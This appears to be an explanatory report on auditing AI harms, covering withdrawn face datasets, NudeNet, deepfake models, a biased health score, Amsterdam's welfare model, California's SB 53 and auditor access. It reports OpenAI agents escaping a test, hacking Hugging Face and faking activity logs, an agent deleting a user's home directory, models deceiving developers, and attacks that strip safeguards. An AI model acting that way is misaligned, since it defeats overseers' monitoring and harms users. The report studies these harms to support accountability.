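Computer-vision researchers do not seem to have published a detailed rebuttal of the surveillance study. In a commentary published alongside it in *Nature*, Jathan Sadowski agreed that the study reveals a close relationship between academic research and surveillance by armies, police and companies, according to a Nature Asia press release (2025).

In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), three graduate students trained in computer science, describe how colleagues reacted when they raised the study's findings. They had read the study in the first month of their degrees. Fellow students were curious but emotionally distant. More senior researchers encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the same technologies, and some warned that they might become known as merely "the ethics person". The experience of three sympathetic readers can't establish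 what the field thinks, but it suggests that one reason for the lack of public argument is that people can be troubled by the findings without seeing what to change in their own projects.

### Withdrawn face datasets

Datasets are easier to trace than ideas because an auditor can check whether the same files turn up again. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan traced three datasets of photographs or video of people. The creators of two of them, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, had withdrawn them in 2019 after critics exposed how they were made and used. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, remained available.

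DukeMTMC came from eight surveillance cameras that filmed people on Duke University's campus in 2014 without their consent, according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020). MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of faces.

Many researchers use modified copies of datasets under other names, which a count of citations to the originals would miss. Peng and colleagues therefore listed the derivatives they could find, collected papers citing the originals or their derivatives, and read 946 papers to see who had actually used the data. Counting citations alone would have greatly overstated the use of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. Of the papers they read, 179 of the 276 that cited MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives had used them, compared with 114 of 275 for DukeMTMC.

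People kept using the data after the withdrawals. Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers and, in those published in 2020, found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, including derivatives. That implies roughly 270 and 370 uses in all the papers that year. The true numbers are probably higher, since the researchers kept finding derivatives that were not on their list.

They identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets, 21 of which made a new application possible. One of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of images of individual people cropped from the original video, and researchers use it to develop software that recognises the same person on different cameras. It became much more popular than the original dataset. Seven derivatives added labels, such as gender, race or "attractiveness", that the people in the pictures had never agreed to.

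Part of the problem was that the creators did not clearly tell people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised and admitted breaking the rules of the university's ethics board, but the apology did not appear in the dataset's official channels. Both datasets' websites disappeared, along with the licences.

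The datasets' licences did little to prevent commercial use. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models already trained on the dataset. Only three passed on the restriction, and the other 18 permitted commercial use. A company could download one of these models and benefit from the photographs without having a copy of them.

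It is hard to find out how many companies have used datasets in products despite licence restrictions. Peng and colleagues looked in online forums, where one person wrote that nearly everyone assumes a dataset's licence does not apply to models trained on it. Another pointed out that it is hard to prove what a commercial model was trained on. Peng and colleagues rightly call this evidence anecdotal. It shows that some developers ignored the restrictions or doubted that they applied, but not which products contain the data.

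*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 found earlier. But its searches relied on Google and the dataset's name, so they would easily miss projects that used a derivative. The search method may account for some or all of the drop.

Some dataset auditors doubt that withdrawal is the right response. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, since copies stay in use and the underlying problems remain. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a dataset with offensive labels, which researchers may need to study, but much weaker for covert video of students and not persuasive for illegal images. In the last two cases, the curator should withdraw the files but keep a public page that explains why and lists the known derivatives.

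### NudeNet

The most serious recent example is NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images used to train software that detects nudity. One or more unnamed users gathered the images from social media, image-hosting services and pornography sites, and the file-sharing site Academic Torrents had offered them since June 2019.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the centre knows or suspects to be child sexual abuse and exploitation material or other harmful material of minors. More than 120 show identified or known victims. The centre combined image matching with manual review but did not look for abuse material that was new to it, so the real number could be higher. Academic Torrents stopped offering the images after a removal notice from the centre.

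Nearly 680 images in 700,000 is about one in a thousand, a far larger share than anyone has confirmed in LAION-5B. Anyone who downloaded the whole collection, including researchers trying to build tools to protect children, would have received all of them.

The centre also found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) trained on it to detect nudity. The centre reviewed 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. Researchers who used the dataset had probably handled illegal files without knowing it. Those who relied on the classifier or model may never have received any of the images, although their results depended on a model trained on them.

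If the 50 works were typical, about 65 of the 250 would have used the dataset itself. This is a rough estimate, because the centre does not say how it chose the 50. The review also does not show how many commercial moderation tools contain the classifier, because companies rarely publish papers about such components.

As with LAION-5B, the illegal images probably made up too small a share to change a model's behaviour much, but copying them was harmful in itself.

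### Deepfake models and their ancestors

The clearest links are between models. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on is useless without the model it was made for, so anyone who publishes one normally has to name that model.

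Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), of the Oxford Internet Institute, used this in *Deepfakes on Demand* to study image generators built to depict real people. They first searched Civitai, a website for sharing such models, for models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

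The researchers then examined 15,349 of the more popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names linked them to Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of freely downloadable image generators. They used each model's name and description to judge whether it was meant to depict an identifiable person.

| Parent family | Models examined | Made to depict a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) |
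| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) |

About 96% of these deepfake models depicted women. Nothing in the descriptions that the researchers examined suggested that anyone had consented. Many tags and descriptions pointed to sexual use, although uploaders often left this out of a model's name. Making such a model took as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a powerful home computer.

Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the release made deepfakes easier to produce. The timing and the high share of such models among Flux models are consistent with this, but other things also changed, including the number of people using these sites.

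The count is strong evidence that people adapted these two families of models to depict others without permission, but weaker evidence of how much harm followed. A download may lead to no images or to thousands, and the researchers generated none themselves for ethical reasons. The count also excludes models that people share privately.

An audit of the parent model's training data would also miss this path. The uploader supplies the 20 pictures of the victim and relies on the parent model for its general ability to produce a realistic image, so removing every photograph of the victim from the original dataset would not have prevented the deepfake. The decisions that mattered were the developer's choice to release a model that anyone can modify, the uploader's choice of subject, and the website's choice to host the result.

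Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, but still hosted nearly 200 of the deepfake models. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people from its pages, but did not clearly ban models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing harmless sample images. Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much better, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models that broke it. This suggests that the site could have done more about deepfake models of real people.

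### Why review at publication misses these paths

University ethics boards review research before it starts, and many AI conferences ask authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, but neither is well placed to track what happens to the research later.

Ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study. Under the US federal rule on research with human subjects, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could therefore approve a study of person recognition without considering who might use the results. Research that uses an existing dataset may also seem to involve no human subjects, which helps explain how NudeNet could spread through so many projects. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wants boards to ask where the data came from and to require reasonable steps to keep abuse material out. These checks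 would help with contaminated data, but not with patents or later models.

Impact statements address later uses, and some correctly identify the danger. *ReGraph* (2026), which describes a model for recognising how hands interact with objects, warns that the technology could be used for mass surveillance and invasive monitoring of workers. The release includes only research code and models trained on 33 kinds of hand movement. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) warns that its search method could help trace a particular building or vehicle across the web. It adds that its test images contain nothing that identifies people, and that a model would need further training on sensitive data before it could be used for surveillance.

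Both precautions apply only to the files the authors released, so a company can still rebuild the published method with its own data and describe it in a patent. The deepfake models also show that the need for further training can offer little protection once a capable model is public. Authors can't do much about this short of withholding the work, so a statement that correctly identifies the risk may have no effect.

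Raman and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that authors engage too little with the possible effects of their work and their responsibility for harm. The habit of calling people "objects" makes this neglect easier, because a reviewer who reads only the text may not realise that a method is used on humans.

Timing is the larger obstacle, because reviewers see a paper before any patent has cited it or anyone has made a derivative. Labeled Faces in the Wild appeared in 2007 as a research benchmark, when face recognition was far less practical than it later became. Ethical concerns about the dataset surfaced more than a decade later, by which time companies were advertising their products' scores on it.

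Peng and colleagues therefore want a dataset's creators, its users and the conferences that publish work based on it to share responsibility for it throughout its life. Creators would state clearly when and why they had withdrawn a dataset, and conferences could require authors to check that they had not used a withdrawn one. But a conference can enforce such a rule only on people who submit papers, and a company can build a withdrawn dataset into a product without publishing anything.

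## How auditors find harms that appear only after deployment

Even a complete record of the papers, datasets and models behind a product would not reveal every harm it does. Some harms arise only once an organisation puts the product to use, for several reasons:

- The people may differ from those in the training data. A welfare model trained mostly on suspicious cases, for example, later has to judge every new applicant.
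- The deployer may use the output for a new purpose, as when a hospital uses a forecast of medical costs to decide who needs care.
- People may change their behaviour. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day can become attached to it, so an update that testers consider an improvement may cause distress.
- The harm may lie in the decision built on the output. The retail chain's hiring tool passed or failed the four-fifths rule depending on how many applicants the manager interviewed.

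### A health score that predicted cost

US hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the largest of these tools.

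The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, including each patient's yearly risk score, insurance claims, costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. They also knew what data the algorithm used and what it predicted, which outsiders seldom know. The developer had excluded race from the data, so a paired test that changed only a patient's race would have found nothing.

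The auditors compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

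The score looked fair by the developer's measure because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Because the score predicted cost, it underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

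To test whether the choice of target was responsible, the auditors trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
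| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%. Few audits connect an unequal outcome to a single design decision so clearly. In their best-known estimate, the auditors calculated that 46.5% of the patients selected automatically would have been Black, rather than 17.7%, if patients at the cut-off had been equally sick whatever their race. That calculation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

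Doctors could have corrected the problem, since the hospital asked them to consider every patient with a score above the 55th percentile, but they corrected very little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

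The auditors contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used past data, so it does not show that any hospital later enrolled different patients.

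The developer's choice to predict cost was ordinary. An actuaries' review of the ten most widely used tools also judged them by how well they predicted cost. Hospitals share the responsibility, because they used a cost forecast to measure need and set the cut-offs.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* traces what happened after the city tried to remove bias from its model, Smart Check, before using it. Smart Check scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

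The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right.

| First version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
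| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was sensible, since those investigations were the system's main harm.

To close the gap, the city retrained the model with different weights on past cases. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to the others, and did the reverse among cases with nothing to investigate. On the earlier applications, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. The city wrote in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

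From June to August 2023, the city used the model on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem. The city ended the project in November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports could not determine the cause. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. That mismatch probably made the cut-off too low, which could explain the excess flags but not why the bias changed direction. The retrained model had looked fair by nationality on the earlier applications, so the more likely explanations are changes in who applied, changes in how staff judged the flagged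 cases, or chance. If 15% of men were wrongly flagged, an auditor would need about 2,000 applicants of each sex to reliably detect a 22% relative difference.

The pilot also replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so nobody could see whom they would have flagged in those months. Earlier data showed that caseworkers, too, had wrongly investigated women more often than men. The pilot therefore shows that the model treated women worse than men, but not whether it treated women worse than the caseworkers would have. The city could have tested this by sending a random half of the applications through the old process.

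### Where auditors learn what to look for

Amsterdam knew which groups to compare. An auditor who does not know where to start depends on reports of harm, and the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. It is roughly

reports = people harmed × share who notice × share of those who report it

Suppose a biased score harms 10,000 people, 10% of them notice, and 5% of those who notice complain, so the auditor receives 50 complaints. If a chatbot fault harms 500 people, all of them notice, and 40% complain, the auditor receives 200. The chatbot fault looks four times as common from the complaints, although the biased score harmed 20 times as many people.

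**Complaints and lawsuits** are good at revealing faults that customers can see, but they miss people who don't know that a system judged them. A Black patient left out of the care programme could not have known that a healthier white patient had got in. Complaint logs also tend to omit people who never used the product, such as someone shown in a deepfake. Lawsuits can force a company to release internal records, but lawyers prefer cases with a serious injury and a defendant who can pay. The recent chatbot lawsuits that Goyal and colleagues mention are therefore better evidence of the kinds of harm that can occur than of their frequency.

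Interviews can reveal how staff use a score and what happens to people afterwards, as in the workshops with families and front-line workers affected by child welfare algorithms. In Amsterdam, an error rate alone would not show how a wrong flag affects a welfare applicant. Lighthouse Reports' earlier investigations found that welfare inquiries could be stressful or even traumatising. But auditors often find interviewees through charities and support groups, which mostly know people with bad experiences, so interviews cannot show how common these harms are.

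Auditors can use public-records requests to obtain code, internal tests and results, but usually only from public bodies. In Rotterdam, journalists used information from such a request to test a welfare model on anonymised data about residents (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). Some of Lighthouse Reports' requests took more than a year, whereas Amsterdam complied at once, apparently because it was proud of its precautions. If careful agencies disclose fastest, the systems that auditors can examine will look better than the rest.

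Amsterdam could not legally hand over data on individual applicants, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran, returning only the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The arrangement is still a useful model for other agencies, preferably with someone independent running the tests.

**Donated data** comes from users who export their chat histories or install software that records what a service shows them. It can reveal personalised results and long conversations that test accounts rarely reproduce. It also includes ordinary use, so auditors can calculate how often harm occurs among donors, but donors may differ from other users. If 2% of users had a harmful conversation and those users were five times as likely as others to donate, about 9% of donors would have had one. Donated data also leaves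 out users who deleted their histories and people harmed by someone else's use.

Incident databases collect reports from many places, which helps auditors spot similar cases. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to search international news, lists more than 17,000 incidents, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The AI Incident Database, which relies on public submissions, has about 1,600 reports. The difference probably reflects how they collect cases more than how much harm occurred. Both miss harms that nobody has publicised, and a sudden increase in press coverage can be mistaken for an increase in harm.

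An entry in an incident database often contains little evidence. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1349* concerns NudeNet, the image collection in which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found illegal files. The entry links to one news report and describes the developers, the systems and the people harmed as "alleged". Software classified the case as "exposure to toxic content", a label that barely describes the harm to the children in the images. The database also groups similar cases as "variants" of the first one. An auditor can use such an entry to find the original evidence, but should not treat the number of entries as the number of victims.

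### Harm reports on Reddit

Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, looked for harms from AI in 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about such harms and sort them into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones.

Some of the posts describe problems that a developer's own logs could easily miss. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms, and patients worried about doctors entering their details into AI tools. One user reported that an AI agent had deleted their home directory. But nobody verified the posts, and 45% of them fell into a category for user frustration, much of which was routine complaints about the product.

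The filter was also less accurate than it first appears. The researchers checked 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected, and reported a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. The precision means that about 30% of the accepted posts, or some 170,000, were not about harm from AI. The recall means that the filter caught 97% of the harm posts in the test, which corresponds to one missed post among the 50 rejected ones. In the full collection, however, the filter rejected far more posts than it accepted. If it wrongly rejected one in 50 there too, it missed about 100,000 harm posts and its real recall was nearer 80%, though one error is too few to give a reliable figure.

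Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70% of the posts in the dataset concern harm to the person writing, so harms to society as a whole seldom appear.

The way the researchers chose communities also affects the trends. They picked the 1,000 with the highest share of harm posts in May and June 2026, then collected posts from those communities back to January 2025. Communities where complaints about AI had only recently become common were therefore more likely to qualify. Rowe and colleagues interpret the monthly rise in posts as a sign of wider adoption and more harm, but some of the rise may come from this selection. Choosing communities by their posts in early 2025 as well would show how much.

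### Tying a reported harm to a system

Auditors can use a comparison group, the timing of a change, or an attempt to reproduce the behaviour to help show whether a system was responsible for a harm. A good comparison group differs from the people affected only in the factor being tested. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with equal scores, then compared models that differed only in what they were trained to predict. Amsterdam had no such comparison group during its pilot.

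Timing helps auditors trace a harm to its cause when the harm begins soon after a known change. Rowe and colleagues found about 8,500 posts expressing grief over a chatbot that had changed or disappeared. The largest peaks came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. In many posts, users mourned a familiar companion, so OpenAI's decisions almost certainly prompted many of the posts. The peaks do not show how many users were distressed, and more than half of the grief posts came from three communities.

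Other events can coincide with an update, so auditors should also look at a similar product that did not change. Suppose posts about distress rise from 4 to 10 per 10,000 users after one chatbot's update, and from 4 to 6 over the same weeks for a rival that had no update. If both would have had the same increase without the update, the update accounts for 4 of the 6 additional posts per 10,000 users.

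Auditors can try to reproduce a reported behaviour with the same inputs and settings, for instance by using simulated users. If they succeed, they have shown that the system can behave that way, but they need the original conversation or the company's logs to show that it did so in the reported case. A failed attempt is weak evidence against the report if the developer has since changed the model. The health score's developer itself reproduced the result on a much larger group, so it is very hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of one hospital.

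### From a system's output to an injury

Showing what a system did is easier than showing that it injured someone. The audit of the health score showed that it ranked many Black patients below healthier white ones. An auditor who wanted to blame the algorithm for a particular patient's hospital stay would also have to show that a better score would have got the patient into the programme, and that the programme would have prevented the stay.

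It is uncertain how much the algorithm affected enrolment in the care programme, because doctors made many of the enrolment decisions. The programme's effect on health is also uncertain, though Obermeyer and colleagues ruled out a large effect on patients' health measures within the same year. Their audit is strong evidence of unfair access to care, but it does not measure how much sicker anyone became.

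Statistics can estimate how much injury a group suffered without identifying who was injured. Suppose 12% of patients left out of the programme go to hospital in a year, and only 10% would have gone if they had been enrolled. Missing the programme would then account for 2 of every 12 hospital stays, or 17%, but the auditor could not tell which ones. Civil courts commonly ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. Group statistics alone would meet that standard only if missing the programme had more than doubled the risk.

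An auditor can prove from a conversation log that a chatbot gave a suicidal user dangerous advice. Whether the advice caused the user's death also depends on the user's earlier state of mind, other influences and what the user would have done without the chatbot. The link was much more direct in Amsterdam, where a flag led straight to an investigation. The remaining doubt was whether a caseworker would have flagged the same person.

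Auditors can sometimes hold someone to account without proving an injury. The health score's developer began working on a new target after confirming the bias, and Amsterdam dropped its model because the pilot missed the city's own goals. Proof of injury matters most when someone seeks compensation or when a law applies only after people have been hurt.

### California's incident-reporting law

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, an incident qualifies only if it meets one of four conditions:

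- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

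A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

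The law would not have covered the health score or Amsterdam's model, since neither was a general-purpose model of that size. It also requires a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up through thousands of separate decisions. A chatbot's role in one user's death would probably not count either, unless the developer had lost control of the model.

The law also failed to apply to a widely publicised security breach in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and hacked the hosting platform Hugging Face. A state official told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. But the law exempts deception only in a test designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a cybersecurity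 test, and Mission Local reports that they faked parts of their activity logs. The fourth condition might therefore have applied if their deception had also demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Some limit makes sense because too many minor reports could make the urgent ones easy to miss. But a breach that injures nobody can reveal a weakness before the weakness leads to serious damage. California could keep the short deadlines for emergencies and give developers longer to report near misses.

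The choice matters beyond California. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They argue that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through a website that Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists cannot obtain them the way Lighthouse Reports obtained Amsterdam's files. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Outside auditors may learn from the summary what kinds of incident occurred, but probably not which company's model was involved.

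## What access auditors need and what they are given

To connect a harm with a developer's decision, an auditor usually has to see more than the public can. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the health score's bias to its target because they knew what the algorithm predicted. Buolamwini and Gebru could not explain the errors they found in face software, because the companies had not disclosed their training data.

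### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives full access to them. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the system and how people use it.

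| What the auditor sees | Kind of access | What it helps the auditor find out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Black-box | How the system treats different people |
| The probability of each possible answer | Grey-box | How close the model came to answering differently |
| Activations, the numbers a model computes while it handles a query | Grey-box | What information the model may be using |
| Weights, with permission to change them | White-box | How the model fails under the strongest attacks or after further training |
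| Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Outside-the-box | What the developer knew and chose |
| Deployment logs | Outside-the-box | What the system did to real users |

An auditor can have one kind of access without another. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights but may know nothing about its training data. A court can make a company hand over documents without letting anyone query the model.

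Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access. The auditor can run any analysis on the model, but only through the developer's servers, and the auditor cannot copy the weights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting auditors test a model without its safeguards, since that is the only way to see what could happen if the safeguards failed. It also recommends giving them incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and letting them interview staff.

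### The case against relying on answers alone

A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors can use queries to prove that it has a fault, but not that it has none. They also have to guess which inputs to try. A developer who knows the tests in advance can improve the results without fixing the underlying problem.

With the weights, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently. Software can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, then choose the changes that lead towards a failure. Casper and colleagues point out that this method produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Researchers developed the attacks on open models, then found that they also worked on the closed ones.

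White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that further training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safeguards. An auditor who can only query the model may see it refuse and never learn that the harmful ability is still there.

Internal access might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. Showing that the model's activations contain no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence. But a failed search for such a trace might only mean that the auditor's method was too weak, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

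Internal documents may matter more than model weights for holding developers to account. Weights can help an auditor explain how a model fails, but they don't record what its developers knew. An internal test report can show that staff found a fault before release, and a design document can show which alternatives they rejected.

While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is too sweeping, but it is reasonable for audits that only need to measure how a system treats people.

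### Trade secrets, privacy and copying

Developers worry that access could expose trade secrets and personal data, or let someone copy the model. Copying is a concern even with black-box access. Goyal and colleagues cite research that used only ordinary queries to infer features of a model, extract some of its training data or train an imitation. Companies already accept that risk from paying customers, so it is a weak reason to refuse auditors the same access.

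The case for secrecy is stronger for internal information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of the company's computing and training are commercially sensitive. Developers also fear that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Measures under discussion included having company staff observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

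Other industries already let outsiders inspect sensitive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could reduce the risk from auditors to roughly the level employees already pose. Employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

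Technical safeguards can help too. An auditor could develop tests on a mock model, then have the developer run them on the real one. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which special hardware protected the model and the tests, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For personal data, a developer could run the auditor's tests and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports.

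Safeguards for the company, such as having its staff watch the auditors, can weaken the audit. A company that sees how it is tested can prepare for the next round, so *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. Supervision may be justified when auditors read confidential training records, but it is much harder to justify while they design tests.

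Developers may also limit access because, as Casper and colleagues note, an audit could expose poor performance or careless management, which could damage a company's reputation or lead to legal liability. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is refusing access to protect trade secrets or to hide such problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with independent arbitration if the two sides disagree.

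### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access an auditor needs, and whether more queries or computing power can make up for less access. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied what the probe could access, how many queries it had, and its number of parameters, which was their measure of computing power.

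| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting falsified answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries available to the probe | between 4 and 100 for each estimate | up to 1,400 for each classifier | between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |
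| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Internal access | Internal access, mostly to one layer |

In the first task, the probe estimated the demographic parity gap, which here is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 points. Internal access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

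This result makes sense because the gap is a difference between the model's answers for the two groups. An auditor who estimates it by subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's would typically be off by up to about 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group, and by up to 1 point with 5,000. Seeing the model's activations does little to reduce the number of queries needed.

The second task simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. A probe given only the yes-or-no decision did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), however many queries or parameters it had, because a plausible "yes" doesn't reveal which input produced it.

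Internal access helped because the activations did not match the question. A neural network processes an input in successive layers, each with its own activations. Access to the raw score behind the decision raised the average AUROC by 0.08. Activations from the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, those from the middle layer almost nothing, and those from the layer nearest the input 0.05. These gains brought the average to only about 0.69, so even full access left many errors when the probe was small or had few queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

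For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which language models judged whether statements were true. Some of the models had instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if one of these models gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

The probe reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the layer nearest the output. It reached 0.98 with that layer and 3,000 transcripts, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

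The average advantage across the four models, 0.92 over 0.90, is small. For Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. The reply text alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so an access rule that suits one model may not suit another.

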